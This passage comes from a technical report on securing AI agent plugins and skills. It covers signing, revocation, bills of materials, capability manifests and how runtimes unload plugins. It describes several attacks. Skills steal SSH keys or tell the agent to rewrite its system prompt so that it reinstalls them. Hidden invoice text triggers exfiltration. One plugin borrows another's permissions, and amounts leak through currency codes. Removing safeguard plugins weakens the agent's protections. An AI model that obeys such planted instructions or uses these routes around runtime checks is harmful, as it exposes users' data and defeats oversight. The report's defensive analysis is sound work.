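None of this helps when the legitimate key holder signs something harmful. The Paperclip clones would have passed every check, because the attacker owned the repository. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the constant re-signing the most controversial part of the design, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. For plugins, re-signing seems worth the trouble, because an attacker who can freeze a channel can also keep users from learning that a plugin is malicious.

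Plugin channels offer at most parts of what TUF provides. In most skill formats, a version means whatever is on the repository's main branch at download time, according to *skills registry threat models*, and logs that would expose a rewritten version are rare or absent. Microsoft's *OpenAPM v0.1*, a specification for packaging agent components, has the user's software check each package's hash before unpacking it, but leaves for version 0.2 a guarantee that published versions never change. Until a channel offers something like TUF, a runtime could at least record the newest version it has accepted from each publisher and ask before accepting an older one.

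### Bills of materials

When someone discovers a flaw or an attack, users have to find out whether they have the affected component. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, usually with their versions, suppliers and dependencies. For invoice-totals, it would list the plugin's own files and the four packages in its dependency closure. If package D, which the plugin needs only indirectly, turns out to be vulnerable, a scanner can search a company's SBOMs and find that invoice-totals includes it.

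The method is harder to apply to skills. Scanners match components to warnings through a standard identifier called a package URL, and as of June 2026 no skill registry had registered a package URL type. Harmful prose is also hard to track, as *skills registry threat models* points out, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction to change its digest while keeping its effect.

An SBOM describes what a plugin contains, and a laptop inventory can show which plugins are installed. Neither shows which skills were presented to the model in a given session or which instructions it loaded. This limit matters more for agents than for ordinary programs. With fifty skills installed, a typical task may use one or two.

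Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agent Skills*, propose a record for each run, which they call a runtime Skill-BOM. It identifies each relevant skill, with its source and version, and notes how far it got:

| State | Meaning for invoice-totals |
|---|---|
| Available | Its files are in a folder the runtime can inspect |
| Exposed | Its name and description are in the model's context |
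| Selected | The model or the user has chosen it for the task |
| Activated | The body of SKILL.md has entered the context |
| Excluded | The runtime considered it and kept it out, for example because of a policy |

The record also links skills that led to one another and connects permission decisions to the actions they governed. A runtime can write the record during the run or reconstruct it later from logs that share the same identifiers. The record would not prove that a skill caused an action, because a model may read instructions and ignore them, so Xia and colleagues treat the links as associations.

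The proposed Skill-BOM combines mechanisms that exist separately, but none of the eight systems that Xia and colleagues compared keeps a complete one. Claude Code and Codex can log which skill took part, what the user permitted and what the tools returned, if the user configures this, but the log formats examined in the comparison do not include the skill's revision. GitHub's Copilot CLI keeps the loaded text, from which an investigator could work out the revision. The revision should be easy to add to the logs of a runtime that already computes a digest at every load.

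### Revoking a plugin

Revoking a plugin means declaring that a version people once accepted must no longer load. The revocation has to override the pin. Otherwise, a runtime that pinned the Paperclip malware on 12 July would keep accepting it because its bytes still match the pinned digest.

Removing a plugin from its registry does not remove the copies people have already installed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* relays Zenity's warning that users had to remove the skills themselves. Deleting a skill does not recover a stolen key, and Zenity Labs advises anyone whose agent ran the script to treat the whole machine as compromised. One skill that Zenity found contained instructions for the agent to change its system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill after a deletion.

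A revocation list lets runtimes act without waiting for each user to learn that a plugin has a problem. OpenScribbler's *MOAT*, a draft protocol for signed skill registries, includes one with four possible reasons for revocation: malicious, compromised, deprecated and policy violation. The user's software blocks plugins listed for a security reason and only warns about the others. It compares content digests, so an entry from one trusted registry also applies to an identical copy from another. This is useful because skills spread by copying. Li and colleagues found 2,538 groups of identical or nearly identical skills on ClawHub, about a fifth of them copied between authors.

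The digests that Zenity Labs published could serve as such a list. One of them, for the first version of `setup-installation.md`, matches all seven copies the attacker made on 11 July. To use it, a runtime needs the digest of each file, so a runtime that stored only one digest for the whole directory would have to hash the files again. Exact matching misses altered copies, and Zenity lists three variants of this file. A list should therefore also be able to block a repository or a publisher, as a separate measure. *skills registry threat models* criticises registries that treat withdrawing a version and banning an author as one operation, because a mistaken malware alert then removes all of the author's honest work.

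Once the plugin is blocked, its users have to work out what it did, and for that they need the record of each run. Suppose the invoice firm changes `+=` to `-=` in `sum.py` by mistake and forgets to change the version number. A customer's first laptop has the reviewed copy. A second laptop, set up after the mistake, has installed and pinned the faulty one. In late March the firm revokes digest 47c2b8f3, and the customer looks through its records:

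| Run | Version | Digest | Use of the plugin | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March, first laptop | 1.4.0 | e81b3d57 | Posted a total | None |
| 11 March, second laptop | 1.4.0 | 47c2b8f3 | Exposed only | None for the accounts |
| 18 March, second laptop | 1.4.0 | 47c2b8f3 | Posted a total | Correct the posted total |

An inventory of installed plugins would show that the second laptop has the faulty copy, but not which total to correct. A log without digests would be worse, because it would list invoice-totals 1.4.0 for all three runs, and the customer would have to check every total or trust them all. The distinction between exposed and activated skills also matters. If an attacker had planted an instruction in the skill's description, the run of 11 March would need investigating, because the model had that description in its context even though it never opened the skill.

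The runtime also needs a rule for when it cannot fetch the current revocation list. If it loads plugins anyway, an attacker can keep a revoked plugin in use by blocking the connection. If it refuses, an outage at the registry stops everyone's agents. A sensible compromise is to give the list an expiry date, as TUF does with its timestamp, followed by a grace period. After that, the runtime could keep loading plugins that only read a few harmless files and suspend those that hold credentials or can send data. Attackers also have reason to steal the power to revoke, since it would let them disable any plugin on machines that subscribe to the list. A registry should therefore require several people to sign each new entry, with a faster route for malware that is already spreading.

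## Capability manifests and how a runtime enforces them

None of the Paperclip clones needed a user's SSH keys to do its advertised job. A runtime that blocked skills from reading those keys would have limited the damage even while the malware went unnoticed. A runtime can set such limits with a capability manifest, a machine-readable list of what a plugin needs to do, such as read one folder or contact one host.

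### Declared, granted, enforced and used

People use the word "permissions" for what a plugin's author declares, what the user grants, what the runtime enforces and what the plugin uses. These can differ widely, as they do for invoice-totals on a laptop without a sandbox.

| | Who or what determines it | For invoice-totals |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The plugin's author | Read the invoices folder and contact the accounting service |
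| Granted | The user or their employer | The same, for this session only |
| Enforced | The runtime and the operating system | No limit beyond the user's own rights |
| Used | The plugin's code and the model's choices | Read 31 invoices and sent one total |

A capability manifest restricts a skill only if the runtime enforces it. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li and colleagues define A as the set of all actions open to the agent and D as the set of actions a skill declares. If nothing confines the skill to D, its instructions can lead the agent to take any action in A, including those the user never agreed to.

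A manifest without enforcement is therefore only a claim. According to open-agent-tools-coder's *Source code for oats.plugins.manifest*, the list of tools and hooks in a plugin's manifest is "purely descriptive", and the program does not compare it with what the plugin does when it starts. The list helps the program display plugins and choose which to activate, but it provides no protection.

### Metere's schema

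*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a detailed way to turn a manifest into enforced limits. The proposal comes from one company, Enclawed, which has its own open-source runtime, and is not an adopted standard. Metere argues that even a signed skill may not behave as its manifest describes, so the runtime should treat every skill as untrusted code until someone has verified it.

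The schema has a vocabulary of nine capabilities.

| Capability | Effect |
|---|---|
| `net.egress(host)` | Contact a host over the network |
| `fs.read(path)` | Read files under a path |
| `fs.write.rev(path)` | Write to a file in a way the runtime can undo |
| `fs.write.irrev(path)` | Delete, overwrite or truncate a file |
| `tool.invoke(name)` | Call a named tool |
| `spawn.proc(cmd)` | Start another program |
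| `publish(channel, …)` | Post to an outside channel |
| `pay(token, amount)` | Transfer money or something else of value |
| `mutate.schema(target)` | Change the structure of a database or configuration |

Every manifest has five mandatory fields. For invoice-totals, they might look like this.

| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `label` | How sensitive the skill is and which area it belongs to | Confidential, finance |
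| `caps` | The capabilities it may use | `fs.read(~/invoices)`, `spawn.proc(python3 sum.py)`, `tool.invoke(post_total)`, `net.egress(accounts.example)` |
| `signer` | A key on the runtime's list of trusted keys | The customer's IT department |
| `version` | A whole number that only goes up | 7 |
| `verification` | How thoroughly somebody has checked the skill | Declared |

The version number lets the runtime reject an old signed manifest once it has seen a newer one, much as TUF does for releases. Here the customer's IT department signs the manifest, rather than the invoice firm, because at the "declared" level the signer states that it has examined the skill.

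The vocabulary has no term for using a password or key. The `post_total` tool needs the user's access token, and the manifest can express this only indirectly, for instance as permission to read the file that holds the token. Metere presents the nine capabilities as a minimum that runtimes can extend, and a capability for credentials would be a sensible first addition.

The runtime asks the user for approval less often when a skill's verification level shows that somebody has checked it, so that users don't start approving calls out of habit. Approval matters most for calls that the runtime cannot undo alone, such as sending an email.

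| Level | What it requires | Irreversible calls listed in the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Ask a person every time |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its manifest | Approve automatically and log |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to do damage | The same, and compare the log with actual changes during the session |
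| Formal | A machine-checked proof shows that the skill stays within its manifest | The same as for "tested" |

Metere calls the formal level aspirational for now. The runtime loads skills at startup, before it reads any outside input, in seven steps:

1. Parse the manifest, and reject it if it has unknown fields or lacks mandatory ones.
2. Find the signer's key on the list of trusted keys.
3. Verify the signature over the manifest and the skill's content together.
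4. Check that the signer may sign skills this sensitive.
5. Check that the user has clearance for the skill.
6. Check that the signer may award the verification level in the manifest.
7. Register the capabilities and the verification level with the gate, the component that approves or refuses tool calls.

If any step fails, the runtime logs the failure and does not load the skill. Step 6 stops a publisher from simply labelling its own skill "formal". The agent cannot raise a skill's level or edit its manifest during a session.

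### One allowed call and one refused call

Suppose the user asks the agent to post the March total. The call passes through four stages:

1. **Request.** The model calls `post_total` with the month and the amount 4,210.50. The runtime matches the call to `tool.invoke(post_total)` and `net.egress(accounts.example)` and logs it.
2. **Decision.** The runtime treats the call as irreversible because it cannot take back a posted total by itself. Both capabilities are in the manifest and the skill's level is "declared", so the runtime approves the call without a prompt.
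3. **Execution.** The tool sends the total, and the runtime logs whether this succeeded.
4. **Audit.** A shared identifier links the log entries into one trace.

Suppose an invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to send a copy of the folder to backup.example. The model follows the instruction and calls a general web request tool. This call needs `net.egress(backup.example)`, which is not in the manifest.

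Metere gives two different rules for this situation. The gate denies any capability missing from the manifest, according to the description of the vocabulary. But the description of the gate says that an undeclared irreversible call goes to a broker, a component that may apply a written policy or ask a person. A broker that denies by default would refuse the upload, but if the broker asks a hurried user, the user might approve it. Outright refusal seems better because it gives the manifest a fixed meaning, and the author can add a host that the skill needs to the next version.

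The discrepancy matters even more for reading files. The gate's rules let reversible calls run at every level, and file reads presumably count as reversible because they change nothing. If so, only the stricter rule would stop the skill from reading folders outside its manifest.

The gate also checks only tool calls. Once it has approved `spawn.proc(python3 sum.py)`, the script runs as an ordinary program and can open any file that the user can. To restrict the script to the invoices folder, the operating system has to confine its process, for example in a container.

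### Tests of enforcement

Metere's tests provide little evidence about whether a manifest restrains a plugin, because the gate approved every irreversible call in them. They tested the audit, in which the runtime compares its log with the changes on disk. In 27,000 simulated runs, the audit found every fault that Metere had inserted, such as a write that bypassed the gate, and raised no false alarms.

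In a second test, models from ten families wrote 9,724 requests to send messages through Discord and Telegram, about half of them adversarial. The open-source runtime caught 76.3 per cent of the adversarial requests and blocked no legitimate ones. According to Metere, the models had failed to make the missed requests harmful. The test covered several defences at once, including a scanner for sensitive data, so it does not isolate the manifest's contribution either.

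*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Its system combines a manifest, user approvals and a check on every tool call. The researchers took 50 skills from a public benchmark, wrote a manifest for each from its safe version, and ran copies containing malicious instructions. Some of these instructions blended in with the skill's normal steps, and others were obvious.

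| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded (of 50), without and with SkillGuard | Obvious attacks (of 50) | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 70.7% → 70.7% |

Across the three agents, SkillGuard cut the success rate of blended attacks from 35.3 to 20.7 per cent and that of obvious attacks from 36.7 to 18.0 per cent. This is still far from confinement, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were on Gemini CLI. With Codex, SkillGuard also blocked about a fifth of the legitimate work.

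SkillGuard partly addresses the problem of scripts by having a second model read each shell command before it runs, along with any scripts it refers to, and list the capabilities they need. In one case, SkillGuard blocked a supposed backup script because it would have sent the user's document to a web address, which the manifest did not allow. The second model could miss what a disguised script does, whereas a sandbox restricts code without having to analyze it.

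Every permission in the manifest was approved during the runs, and Pan and colleagues point out that a real user might have refused some. But the tests also favoured SkillGuard, because the manifests came from the harmless versions of the skills. A malicious publisher would write its own manifest and could declare that the skill needs to send data to the web. The results therefore apply best to an attacker who can change a skill's instructions but not its manifest.

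### Signing the permissions with the code

Signing only the code doesn't protect the manifest from tampering. Suppose the invoice firm signs only its code's digest. An attacker who controls the download changes only the manifest, replacing `fs.read(~/invoices)` with `fs.read(~)`. The digest still matches and the signature is still valid, so the runtime lets the plugin read the user's whole home directory. An instruction hidden in an invoice could then lead the agent to private files, even though the code isn't malicious.

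uni_plugin's *verify.rs*, part of a plugin library in the Rust programming language, had this flaw and now contains the repair. Its signature used to cover only the hash of the code. It now covers the whole manifest except the signature field itself, since a signature cannot cover itself. The hash is one of the manifest's fields, so one signature protects the permissions and the code together. The library's developers test this by signing a read-only manifest, adding permission to write and leaving the hash unchanged. The library now rejects the altered manifest, which the old version would have accepted.

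The repair works only if publishers include the hash in the manifest and users turn on signature checks, which are off by default. If the hash is missing, the library accepts any code with that manifest. A middle setting for signature checks warns about unsigned manifests but still accepts them, so an attacker can get around the check by deleting the signature. Only the strictest setting, which rejects every unsigned manifest, prevents this.

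In Metere's schema, the signature covers both the manifest and the content. An ordinary skill keeps its permissions in the header of SKILL.md, so a digest of the whole directory covers them. The risk that permissions change without changing the digest is greatest when a marketplace keeps them in its own catalogue, apart from the files.

### Permission systems compared

Skills have only one common field that resembles a list of permissions. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines `allowed-tools` as an optional list of tools that are "pre-approved to run", marks it as experimental and warns that support may vary. Despite its name, the field mostly removes approval prompts rather than restricting which tools a skill can use. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code lets a skill use the listed tools without asking until the user sends another message, and unlisted tools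 remain available under the usual rules. Li and colleagues add that Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores the field.

Claude Code has another field, `disallowed-tools`, that does take tools away. However, the restriction ends with the user's next message, while the skill's instructions stay in the conversation for the rest of the session. The field is also not part of the shared standard, and Anthropic warns that skills containing it will fail to upload to claude.ai. Skill authors therefore have no portable way to restrict their own skills.

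OpenClaw makes more use of its manifest. During setup, it rejects any model provider or command-line back end that a plugin tries to register without having declared it. An installed plugin can have a trusted role in deciding which tool calls go ahead only if it declares each policy it uses for this and the user explicitly enables the plugin. After a user approves a plugin, the runtime inspects the files again, so the approval does not apply to a plugin that has changed in the meantime. These rules control what a plugin adds to OpenClaw but do not restrict what its code does to the computer. OpenClaw describes one of its declared contracts as "not a sandbox against malicious native plugins".

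Older systems outside the world of agents enforce their lists more fully.

| System | Who sets the permissions | Status | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills' `allowed-tools` | The skill's author | Advisory as a limit | Every tool that is not on the list |
| OpenClaw's manifest | The plugin's author, with some choices left to the user | Enforced for some registrations, advisory otherwise | Files, network and the runtime's memory |
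| WebAssembly with WASI | The program that runs the module | Enforced | Anything the module does with the access it receives |
| Deno | The user who starts the program | Enforced | Programs that it has permission to start |
| Android | The app's author, with user approval for sensitive permissions | Enforced | The internet permission covers every host |
| Chrome extensions | The extension's author, with user approval | Enforced | An extension can ask for access to every website |

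WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled code. A module can affect the outside world only through functions that the host program gives it, and WASI is a standard set of such functions for files, the network and other resources. If the host gives the module access only to the invoices folder, the module cannot open files elsewhere. Astrid, a toolkit for building agent runtimes, can run plugins as WebAssembly and puts a security gate on their calls to the host. This would suit `sum.py` well once someone adapted it, but not SKILL.md, because the model reads its prose directly.

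A JavaScript program running in Deno can't access files or the network unless the user allows it, for example with `--allow-read=invoices`. Any packages the program depends on get the same permissions. If the user also allows the program to start other programs, those run outside Deno's limits. An agent's shell tool creates the same problem.

If a new version of an extension needs permissions that would trigger a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. Skill loaders that update automatically could usefully do the same when a new version requires more access.

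### How often manifests and behaviour differ

When a system enforces permissions, developers tend to ask for too many. In 2011, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that about a third of 940 Android apps requested permissions they did not need. *Beyond Maliciousness* found that skills tend to request too few. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header used `allowed-tools`, and the study compared those lists with what each skill's files would let an agent do.

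| Result | Skills (of 770) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The list leaves out something the skill can do | 457 | 59% |
| The list includes something the skill does not need | 304 | 39% |
| The list matches | 166 | 22% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because 157 skills had both kinds of error. Authors most often left out shell commands and network access, and the unnecessary permission they most often added was to read files. The study's plausible explanation is that an Android app cannot use a permission it has not requested, so its author has a reason to request many, whereas a skill can use tools it does not list.

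The 59 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a skill's author who leaves the shell off the list may want the user to confirm each command, and in Claude Code the omission has that effect. The unnecessary entries are more worrying, because they remove prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. The study used its own scanner to infer what each skill could do, with no independent data to check it against. Sandbox runs gave the results some support, since 54 of the 91 skills that visibly used a comparable capability used one they had not declared.

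*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) identified 94 skills that requested permissions well beyond their stated purpose. Its composite example is a tool for fixing code style that requests permission to read and write the entire disk and contact any host.

The mismatch goes beyond permissions. *SkillConsist* (2026) compares a skill's description with what its instructions and code do. It counts three kinds of inconsistency: behaviour that conflicts with the description, described behaviour that is missing, and extra behaviour that the description omits. Its test set of 633 human-reviewed skills includes 442 marked inconsistencies. An agent misled by an inaccurate description may start a skill that does more than the user wanted.

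### A permission that suits one request and not another

Even an accurate manifest does not show whether an action fits the user's current request. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a skill called deep-work, which records work sessions and charts them. When a user asks only to see the chart, the skill's instructions also tell the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram and to collect the computer's network settings and command history.

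They call an action *a* over-privileged for a request *p* if the request does not authorise it or if the agent could complete the task without it:

over-privileged(*a*, *p*) = not authorised(*a*, *p*) or unnecessary(*a*, *p*)

SkillScope tests this in four steps:

1. Map the actions in the skill's instructions and code, along with the links between them.
2. Pick out actions that do not seem to fit the skill's stated purpose.
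3. Generate requests that a user might make of the skill.
4. For each request, check whether it authorises the action, then run the skill again without the action and see whether the task still succeeds.

Nearly one in ten skills from public marketplaces (6,590 of 68,312) had at least one over-privileged action. SkillScope scored 94.5 per cent on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, on 200 skills that the researchers labelled by hand.

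With invoice-totals, a user might ask, "What was the March total?" and the agent might post the total as well as report it. Metere's gate would approve the `post_total` call without a prompt because the manifest includes it. A manifest sets only an upper limit, so an action can stay within it and still be inappropriate.

Wu and colleagues rewrite the skill so that a questionable action runs only when the request requires it. In their tests, this removed 88.6 per cent of the over-privileged actions, and every legitimate task still succeeded. But rewriting changes the skill's digest, so the new copy needs its own review and pin. Rewriting also cannot stop the model from choosing too powerful a skill. The benchmark *FORTIS* (2026) tests whether agents choose broader skills or stronger tools than a request needs.

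### Borrowing another plugin's permissions

Suppose the user also installs invoice-style, a skill that offers advice on wording invoices. It has no scripts and its manifest lists no capabilities, but its text includes an instruction to post a "test total" of 9,999 after each edit. The model follows the instruction and calls `post_total`, which belongs to invoice-totals and has every permission it needs. The gate allows the call, so a plugin with no permissions has caused a change to the user's accounts.

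In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy called this kind of failure the confused deputy. The deputy is a program, here the agent, that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

Pan and colleagues' SkillGuard would probably miss this attack, because it checks every call against one permission list for the whole session, and each loaded manifest adds to that list. Metere's gate is narrower because it applies only the active skill's policy. But the instructions of both skills may be in the context together, and the runtime cannot reliably determine which sentence led the model to make a call.

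A runtime could allow only the actions that every skill in the context is permitted to take. That would stop the false posting, but it would also stop invoice-totals from working whenever invoice-style was loaded. Authors would probably respond by listing more permissions than their skills need.

Another approach is to give each plugin its own context. Claude Code's `context: fork` setting does this for a skill by running it in a subagent, a second agent with a separate context. If the runtime also limited that subagent to the skill's permissions, invoice-style could not reach `post_total`. But the subagent returns text to the main agent, and that text could repeat the instruction. To prevent that, the runtime would have to accept only a fixed kind of result, such as a corrected invoice, and keep the model from treating it as instructions. Separation also defeats the purpose of some skills,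 such as style guides, which are useful only if they influence the agent that does the writing.

For calls that change accounts or move money, the runtime can prompt the user to confirm the exact amount. A user who saw 9,999 would probably notice. This works if prompts are rare, which is why Metere's schema is designed to remove unnecessary ones.

### Two harmless manifests that leak data together

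Two plugins can together leak data even if each stays within a reasonable manifest. Suppose invoice-reader may read the invoices folder but has no network access, and exchange-rates may contact rates.example but cannot read files. An attacker hides an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to add the invoice's amount to its next exchange-rate request. The agent gets the amount from invoice-reader and passes it to exchange-rates, which sends it to rates.example.

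Researchers demonstrated a similar leak on Android in 2011 with Soundcomber, an app that extracted credit card numbers from phone calls. Soundcomber lacked internet permission, so it passed the numbers through shared settings, such as the vibration setting, to a second app that had it.

A marketplace can look for dangerous combinations within one skill. *Beyond Maliciousness* counted 397 skills with signs of both credential access and network access, and suggests that reviewers read such skills by hand. But a marketplace does not know which plugins a user will combine, so a check across plugins would have to run on the user's machine. Fifty plugins form 1,225 pairs, and the check would raise an alarm for almost everyone, because half the skills in the study showed signs of shell access, and a shell can usually both read files and send data.

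The runtime can guard against leaks more directly by tracking the data. It labels each piece of data by sensitivity and checks the label before anything leaves. Under Metere's rule, when two labels are combined, the result has the higher sensitivity, every area listed in either label, and only the releases allowed by both. If the amounts are confidential and rates.example may receive only public data, the runtime refuses the request.

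Anything in the context may influence what the model writes. The model can also reword an amount or convert it to another currency, so searching outgoing text for the original figure is not enough. Treating everything the model writes after reading an invoice as confidential is safe, but it prevents the agent from looking up an exchange rate for the rest of the session. Metere calls the combining rule "correct but blunt" and leaves open the problem of how to lower labels safely.

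A runtime can lose less by splitting the work between contexts. One model requests the euro-to-dollar rate without seeing the invoices, and another reads the invoices and does the sums. This works only if the request doesn't depend on the invoices. If the currency appears only in the invoices, some information has to pass from the second context to the first.

Separate processes, private storage and sandboxing can stop two plugins from exchanging data through shared files or memory, but they cannot stop an agent from copying one plugin's output into another plugin's input. Astrid gives each plugin its own storage, which other plugins cannot read, and has operating-system sandbox profiles for tool servers.

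The runtime can also narrow what a tool accepts. If exchange-rates takes only two currency codes, the agent cannot add an amount in plain figures. With about 180 currencies, each pair of codes can still carry nearly 15 bits, so two requests can encode any amount under a million to the nearest cent. Encoding an amount this way is much harder for an attacker to arrange, and the unlikely currency pairs would stand out to anyone who read the log.

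## What it means to unload a plugin

A capability manifest limits what invoice-totals can do while it is installed. Suppose the customer changes accounting software and no longer wants the plugin. The runtime probably has a button to remove it, but "removed" could mean anything from hiding the plugin from the model to erasing everything the agent learned through it.

### Five senses of unloading

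The senses below run from the weakest to the strongest. Each example shows that a runtime can achieve one without the next.

| Sense | What is true afterwards | How the next sense can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | The runtime stops offering the plugin to the model or rejects calls to it | The definition of `post_total` stays in the registry, ready to switch back on |
| Deregistered | The registry has no entry for the plugin, so nothing can call it through the runtime | The process running `server.py` is still alive |
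| Code gone from memory | No running process contains the plugin's code | The March total is still in the accounts |
| Effects reversed | Everything the plugin changed is back as it was | The agent's notes still give the March total as 4,210.50 |
| Derived information erased | Nothing that came from the plugin is left, including copies and summaries | None |

The senses are ordered by how much a removal has to accomplish, but a removal can satisfy a stronger sense without satisfying the weaker ones. For example, the customer could delete the March total by hand while the plugin is still enabled. A runtime that reports a plugin as "unloaded" should therefore specify which senses apply.

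Each sense of unloading also requires different things for different kinds of plugin. A skill's scripts usually finish within seconds, so the closest thing a skill has to code in memory is the text of SKILL.md in the model's context. The user cannot remove a remote tool server's code and can only stop calling the server and revoke any access token it holds.

Unloading a plugin in the strongest sense is not always best. For example, a business may have to keep its posted totals for the tax authorities even after it unloads the plugin that posted them.

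### Active modules and the state of the world

Ji (2026), in *Reconfigurable Action Theories*, offers a precise way to describe what a removal changes. The theory represents an agent runtime at any moment as a pair ⟨K, s⟩, where K is the set of active modules and s is the state of the world. A module is a formal description of a plugin or another component that the runtime can load. It contains four things:

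- facts that can change, such as whether a tool is registered
- actions, such as a tool call
- rules for what the actions do and when something blocks them
- starting values for the module's own facts.

The state s specifies which facts are true. Some facts and actions belong to a core that is always present. Loading a module adds it to K and gives its private facts their starting values. Unloading removes it from K, so its rules no longer apply and its private facts disappear from s. Core facts keep their values unless a rule changes them. A designer can write such a rule, for example to release a resource the runtime had reserved for the module.

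Ji's main example is an agent that needs to multiply 23 by 17 and has no calculator. A dash in this table means that the fact does not exist at that point, not that it is false.

| Step | Active modules | Task finished | Calculator registered | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | No | – | – |
| Load the calculator | Calculator | No | No | None |
| Register it | Calculator | No | Yes | None |
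| Multiply | Calculator | No | Yes | 391 |
| Unload the calculator | None | No | – | – |
| Load it again | Calculator | No | No | None |

Reloading a plugin does not restore the state it had before it was unloaded. The calculator is active again, but it is unregistered and has lost its answer, because its starting values come from its description, not its previous run. To preserve such state, a runtime has to save and restore it separately.

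Unloading a plugin also may not restore the state from before it was first loaded. If the agent had marked the task as finished before unloading the calculator, the task would have stayed finished, because its status is part of the core. Restarting a misbehaving plugin has the same limits. If the accounts are part of the core, reloading invoice-totals might end its login to the accounting service, but it would not correct a wrong total already in the accounts.

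Loading or unloading a module changes the rules. Under the theory, the rules in force before the change determine whether it may happen and what it does directly, and the resulting state must satisfy the rules in force afterwards. A module's blocking rules can therefore prevent its unloading but not its loading. That could be useful when a plugin is in the middle of a payment, but a malicious plugin could use such rules to resist removal, so a secure runtime should let the user override them.

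### Tests on three runtimes

Ji compared models of this kind with recorded runs of three agent runtimes: DeepSeek Harness, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and Pi and OpenHands, which programmers use for coding agents. Each attempt was a tool call, a change to a component or a write to a file by an outside program. The model had to give the exact next state when the runtime carried out an attempt, and show that no next state was possible when the runtime refused it.

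| Runtime | Attempts | Carried out | Refused | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness | 39 | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| Pi | 24 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| OpenHands | 13 | 12 | 1 | 13 |

Two methods of computing the predictions, one of them a general-purpose logic solver, each got all 76 right. The individual cases are more informative than this perfect score, because Ji wrote each model for the workflow it was used to predict, and each model had only one optional module. The score is good evidence that the theory can describe real component changes, but not that it could forecast how an unfamiliar runtime behaves.

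In Pi, the test disabled echo, a tool that returns whatever text it receives. Pi rejected direct calls to the tool but kept its definition, and the tool worked again once the test re-enabled it. In Ji's model, disabling echo changes one fact in s and leaves the module in K.

In another Pi test, Pi left a search tool off the list of tools the model could call. A direct call failed, but a second tool still called the search tool internally and got results. The internal calls stopped working only when the tool server withdrew the search tool. Hiding a tool from the model therefore does not necessarily make it impossible to call.

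The OpenHands test used a tool that doubles a number. The test called it with 21, got 42, and had a separate file editor write the result into a report. After the tool server withdrew the tool, another call to it failed, but the report still contained 42. A removal can be correct without undoing everything the plugin contributed to. Most users would surely want this, since someone who removes a calculator after finishing a report does not expect the report to lose its figures.

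The failed call in that test used a definition the client had saved, and it reached the server before failing, so the refusal depended on the server. A malicious server could drop a tool from its list but still answer calls from clients that kept the old definition. To rule this out, the runtime has to discard or block the saved definition.

### Removing a plugin that was a safeguard

DeepSeek Harness has an optional plugin that lets an agent change an existing file only if the agent has seen the file's current version. This prevents the agent from overwriting somebody else's work by accident. Ji's test took a one-line file through the following steps:

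1. With the plugin loaded, the agent tried to write to the file without reading it, and the harness refused.
2. The agent read the file and then edited it successfully.
3. An outside program changed the file. The harness refused the agent's next write until the agent had read the file again.
4. The test unloaded the plugin, and the outside program changed the file once more. The agent's next write succeeded without a read and erased the outside program's change.
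5. The test reloaded the plugin. The plugin's record of what the agent had seen was gone, so the harness again refused to write until the agent read the file.

The unloading in step 4 correctly removed the plugin's check and left the file tool unchanged, but it made the agent more likely to destroy data. Removing a plugin that restricts other tools is risky, even though people tend to think of removing plugins as the cautious choice. An attacker who gained the power to unload plugins would probably start with the restrictive ones.

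Ji's theory suggests a way to identify in advance which plugins can be removed without affecting the rest of the system. If a module shares no facts or actions with the rest of the system, or reads existing facts without changing them or blocking existing actions, then under some further technical conditions those actions have the same possible results with or without it. The doubling tool in OpenHands meets this test, but DeepSeek's policy plugin fails it because it blocks another plugin's writes. A runtime could approximate the test by checking whether a plugin has registered any hook that can refuse other plugins' calls. If so, the runtime could require the same approval for removing it as for installing a powerful plugin.

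However, watching for removals would not be enough. Pi has a planning mode in which the agent can read files but not change them. When the agent leaves the mode, the restriction ends but the extension that enforces it stays loaded.

Checking a single, fully described step against a model is fast, so a runtime could check a proposed removal before carrying it out. Searching for a sequence of steps that reaches a goal is much slower. Ji tested this on generated problems that required loading, using and unloading each tool. With 64 tools, working out the result of a given sequence took about 9 seconds, and finding a sequence took over three minutes. With 128 tools, the search reached its 20-minute limit. Somebody also has to write the model, and no formal check can establish that its rules match the software.

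The theory also allows only one action at a time and has no built-in way to represent unfinished work. If the user unloads invoice-totals just after the agent calls `post_total`, the accounting service may record the total after the plugin is gone. Ji proposes an extension that would track such requests, so that a removal could wait for them or recover from them.

### The retirement certificate

Skills can contain safeguards too, often as a sentence or two among ordinary instructions. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) studies what happens when developers delete instructions that a newer model no longer seems to need. One skill in the study operates a living-room camera. It explains how to start a video stream, which a capable model may already know. It also requires that everyone in the home has given consent within the past 90 days. If every test request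 comes from a home where everyone has consented, deleting the consent rule doesn't change the results, so the rule looks as redundant as instructions the model already knows.

Zhan and colleagues propose a test called a retirement certificate:

1. Start with a request that the skill permits, such as streaming the camera to a resident's phone.
2. Write versions that ask for exactly the same action but change one fact so that the skill forbids it. For example, one resident may have withdrawn consent.
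3. Run the permitted and forbidden requests with the full skill and with the reduced one.
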